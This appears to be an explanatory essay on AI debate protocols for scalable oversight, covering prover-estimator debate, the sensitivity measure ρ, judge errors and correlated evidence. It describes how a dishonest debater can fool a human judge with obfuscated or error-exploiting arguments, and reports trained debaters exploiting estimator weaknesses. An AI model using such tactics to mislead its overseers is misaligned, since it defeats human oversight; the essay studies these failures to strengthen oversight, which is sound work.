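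Bob can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof, and in both cases nearly every step the judge checks will hold. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the trick in the factoring example. They were more worried that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They do this by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this many times, a liar has plenty of false but plausible claims to build on, and doesn't know which ones are false.

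They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Bob estimates and Alice chooses

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, Alice offers subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, rather than having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim to pursue and may declare Bob's estimate too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error, and Bob's score is the reverse of hers. The error is the gap between Bob's estimate and the probability implied by his new estimates for smaller subclaims, except in the last round, when it is the gap between his estimate and the judge's verdict.

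Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges. Exactly one contains a factor, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. If Alice says one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 points if the range is empty, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points if it isn't, so her expected gain is zero. The same is true if she says the estimate is too high.

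Bob also has to say how the subclaims depend on each other. Here he says that exactly one of the ten is false, which agrees with his belief that the number isn't prime. If he treated the ranges as independent, his estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten are empty, and Alice could score by pointing out the inconsistency. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of true and false. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the bound on the computing effort Bob may need grows even faster than the number of combinations, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

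An honest Alice has a different problem. Suppose she correctly claims that ten steps all hold. Bob gives each step a 95% chance and adds that no two would ever fail together. His estimates then imply a 50% chance that some step fails, although each estimate is off by only 5 points, and Alice can score only for those small errors. The sensitivity measure ρ describes how much such errors can grow. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than δ, then

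error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × δ

For ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. A decomposition is stable if its ρ is small, which in a large argument means that the conclusion survives if the judge rules differently on a few subclaims. An honest Alice needs to find only one stable decomposition. If she can't, she loses even though she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a liar. This definition of stability comes from a July 2026 revision of the paper, made after three new co-authors found and repaired an error in the original proof.

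These guarantees hold for debaters who already play well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on questions about long passages of text. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. They report that the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped exchanging useful information. They argue that the model's size is not the only cause, because training doesn't necessarily find the strategies the theory recommends. But even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable debaters.

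### 66 papers out of 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which shares four authors with the revised paper on prover-estimator debate, describes a protocol that replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler choice. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise he picks one subclaim, and Alice has to break that down in turn.

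The paper's example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, and Alice has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a misreported paper, slightly more than a quarter.

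If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object instead that the argument is too sensitive.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Misreported papers if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | at least 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
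| 66 | at least 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Here ρ is 1 divided by the chance in the third column. When some subclaims matter more than others, Bob should pick them more often, and he can calculate how often to pick each one from the structure of the argument. ρ is then 1 divided by his chance of finding a false subclaim, wherever Alice has hidden it. This is the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate. The new protocol's guarantees are stronger, because they hold for every question instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

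Alice must defend her false answer about a paper with further subclaims, and Bob has to pick a false one again at each level. If ρ is at most 4, his chance of succeeding at all d levels is at least 1 in 4ᵈ. For three levels that is 1 in 64, so about 190 separate runs of the debate would catch a lying Alice 95% of the time. A three-level tree that splits every claim into 99 has far more leaves than that, 970,299. In general, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ. But if every subclaim must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and this advantage disappears. For example, a tree that splits each claim into three at each of four levels has 81 leaves, and ρᵈ is also 81.

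### When the judge accepts all 17

Both protocols treat the judge's answer at a leaf as true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols to address, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does not discuss it. But the effect of such errors can be worked out from the protocols' rules.

Suppose all 17 misreported papers make a statistical mistake of a kind that the judge doesn't recognise. Bob picks one of them in about a quarter of the runs, the judge accepts Alice's false subclaim about it, and Alice wins. She also wins the other runs, because she told the truth about the papers Bob picked in those. More runs don't help, because the judge approves every false subclaim Bob finds.

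Scattered errors help Alice much less. If the judge would wrongly accept only 12 of the 17, Bob has a 5 in 66 chance per run of picking a paper that the judge rejects, and 40 runs would expose Alice about 96% of the time. She could avoid all risk by claiming only papers that the judge will accept, but she would have at most 61, which would put ρ above the limit of 4. Under that limit, a liar who wants to be safe when making a majority argument must find at least 17 papers that the judge gets wrong, which may be easy if errors cluster by claim type.

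A dishonest Alice also has no reason to choose a majority argument. An argument with a single subclaim has a ρ of 1, the lowest possible value, because Bob must pick the false subclaim. The false argument about the flagged training run has three subclaims that must all hold, so its ρ of 3 is within the limit. Bob already knows that the 95% subclaim is the false one, so he picks it, but a judge who neglects base rates rules against him.

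This happens because ρ measures how hard it is to find a flaw, not how many mistaken verdicts would change the result. Flaws are easy to find in a short argument. Under Irving's rule, by contrast, a claim that rests on one leaf always loses. A protocol could combine the two requirements by also requiring the conclusion to survive the reversal of any one leaf. This would block the argument about the flagged run, but it would also block a correct proof that 91 is 7 times 13.

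In prover-estimator debate, the judge's errors also change what Bob learns. If he gives the 95% subclaim its true probability of almost zero and the judge accepts the subclaim, Alice gains nearly a full point for saying his estimate was too low, so Bob does better by predicting the verdict. With enough training, his estimates will match the judge's beliefs and support the false claim from the start of the debate.

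### One wrongly rejected leaf

Suppose that Alice is honest and all 66 papers support her claim, but the judge would wrongly reject one of them. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* repeats the debate to catch a liar at least once, so it rejects Alice's answer if she loses any run. An honest Alice must therefore win every run. The paper's proof that she can, whatever Bob does, relies on the judge agreeing with her at every leaf. A dishonest Bob can go straight to the paper that the judge misjudges. That one error then defeats a true claim, even though the claim would still hold without 16 of the papers.

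One remedy would be to have a program, instead of Bob, pick the subclaims at random with the odds the protocol prescribes. This doesn't hurt an honest Bob, because he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false to play his part. With only one level, it takes 11 runs to catch a liar 95% of the time, and the program would have about a 15% chance of picking the misjudged paper during those runs. But the danger grows with depth. If the judge wrongly rejects the leaf in 1% of runs, an honest Alice who needs to win 190 runs has about an 85% chance of losing at least one.

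With random picks, the protocol could also allow a few defeats. At one level, a liar loses at least a quarter of the runs, while an honest Alice whose judge errs 1% of the time loses one in a hundred. In 40 runs, the liar should lose about ten or more and Alice probably none, so a limit of four defeats would usually separate them. But the liar might lose only 1.6% of runs at three levels and only 0.4% at four, which is less often than the honest Alice. Allowing defeats therefore works only if the judge's error rate is well below 1 in ρᵈ, which is very demanding in deep debates.

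Alice can also protect herself by conceding subclaims. If 70 papers support her claim and she expects the judge to decide that four of them don't, she can say those four don't support it and claim only the other 66. Her conclusion is still true and ρ is still below 4. But she has given four false answers because the judge would agree with them, and training will reward her for it.

In Chen and colleagues' protocol, a single wrong answer from the judge does not decide the debate, because an honest system lists the judge's wrong answers along with the right ones. Each wrong answer uses up only part of the error that the computation can tolerate. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, their robustness condition is a special case of a bounded ρ in which every answer has equal weight. A computation that tolerates changes to 1% of its answers has a ρ of roughly 100 at most.

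The drawback is that someone must write down the whole computation in advance, whereas debaters can develop an argument as they go. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to do. Much of the research people want debate for is of this kind, since nobody can list beforehand every question that bears on whether a new AI system is safe.

### Evidence that fails together

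Stability also matters when safety tests share an assumption and so may all be wrong together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that three research papers can depend on each other even if no two of them appear connected, and that new facts can suddenly link papers that had seemed separate. For example, a system might learn to interfere with its own training, which would undermine every paper that had assumed it couldn't.

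Debate handles such links poorly, partly because of how it combines subclaims. In Irving and colleagues' version, a conclusion follows if all its subclaims are true. A safety assessment instead has to combine the probabilities of its subclaims, and the result depends on how those subclaims are related.

In the majority example, suppose each of the 66 papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the claim fails if 17 or more are wrong.

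| How the errors are related | Chance that the claim fails |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 1 in 5,000 |
| All 66 share one flaw | 10% |
| The worst possible pattern | 39% |

The last figure is ρ × 10%. The definition of stability limits only each subclaim's own chance of error and allows the errors to be related in any way, so this figure is an upper limit that covers the worst case. It is a poor estimate because the true chance could be nearly 2,000 times lower. To guarantee a risk below 1%, Alice would need each paper to have less than about a 0.26% chance of being wrong, and few research papers are that reliable.

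Bob can do better in prover-estimator debate, because he states how the subclaims at each step are related. He could say, for example, that ten tests will probably all hold or all fail. But the next round receives only his probability for the one subclaim that Alice picks, so the protocol drops information about assumptions that different branches share. Alice could make a shared assumption explicit by listing it as its own subclaim, but the whole conclusion would then depend on one verdict. She also can't list an assumption that nobody has noticed.

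*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests replacing a large body of research with a few new results that capture most of its findings. Reviewers would have fewer relationships between results to work out, but each judging error would matter more because fewer verdicts would support the conclusion.

Judges' errors can be correlated in the same way. The 17 papers in the earlier example might use different data and methods, and their authors might never have met, but the judge will still get all of them wrong if they contain the same kind of statistic and the judge misreads it each time. A type of claim that judges handle badly therefore links the subclaims that rely on it, and Bob can't discover that link by studying only the evidence.

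### Treating the judge as a black box

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose a checker sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help, and must decide whether Alice's conclusion holds after asking the judge about some of the leaves. If the checker asks too few questions, there is always a second possible judge whose answers reverse the conclusion but differ from the first judge's only on leaves the checker rarely asks about. The checker usually can't tell the two judges apart, so it will often be wrong about one of them.

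If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions for d levels to be right at least 95% of the time with either judge. With a ρ of 4, that is at least 58 questions for three levels and about 944,000 for ten. This assumes that every leaf has a different question and that the judge is a black box, so the checker can learn about the judge only by asking it questions. One answer then gives no information about any other.

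Someone who neglects the base rate for one flagged run will probably neglect it for the next. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concludes that further progress depends on relaxing the black-box assumption. A result in computer science illustrates the potential gain, since a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of any true claim in PSPACE, but only if the checker has the full description of the computation. According to the paper, it is implausible that anyone could read human judgment as code, but a weaker assumption about the structure of that judgment may still be possible.

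Chen and colleagues analyse one such assumption, that the answers to all possible questions follow a low-degree polynomial, a kind of smooth formula. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points. If a dishonest system commits to a low-degree polynomial that gives even one false answer, that polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose the error.

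This works for a database, because a standard method extends its entries to such a polynomial. It's hard to see how it could work for a person, since the random point is usually a mathematical blend of several questions, which nobody has an opinion about. Irving points out that the same algebra could give any problem plenty of independent evidence, making it look stable. He excludes this trick by requiring that Alice know how to answer her own subclaims. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for protocols that need only a "learnable" judge, one whose answers a simple machine learning model could predict.

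Knowledge of claim types is an assumption of this kind, although neither paper considers it. Its most direct use would be to test whether an argument still holds if the judge is wrong about every subclaim of one type. In the majority example, Alice can lose 16 of her 66 papers and keep a majority, so she would pass if no more than 16 of them relied on the same type. This test is less demanding than Irving's rule, which lets Bob choose any set of questions within his limit. To pass with 17 false papers, a dishonest Alice would have to spread them over at least two types and find a judge who is wrong about each.

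The test would also reject the three-part argument about the flagged run, because its conclusion depends entirely on one claim about conditional probability. An honest Alice with an equally short argument would have to restate that claim as counts or support it another way. Someone would still have to list the types of claim and decide which subclaims belong to each, and debaters would learn to disguise one type as another.

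Claim types are less likely to reduce the number of questions. To get below the ρᵈ limit, a checker must infer the answers at many leaves from a few verdicts. Knowing that judges accept 60% of false claims of some type helps predict how often they will err, but doesn't identify which of Alice's subclaims is false. Even a rule that predicted 99% of the judge's verdicts would leave exceptions, and Alice could place her false subclaim among them.
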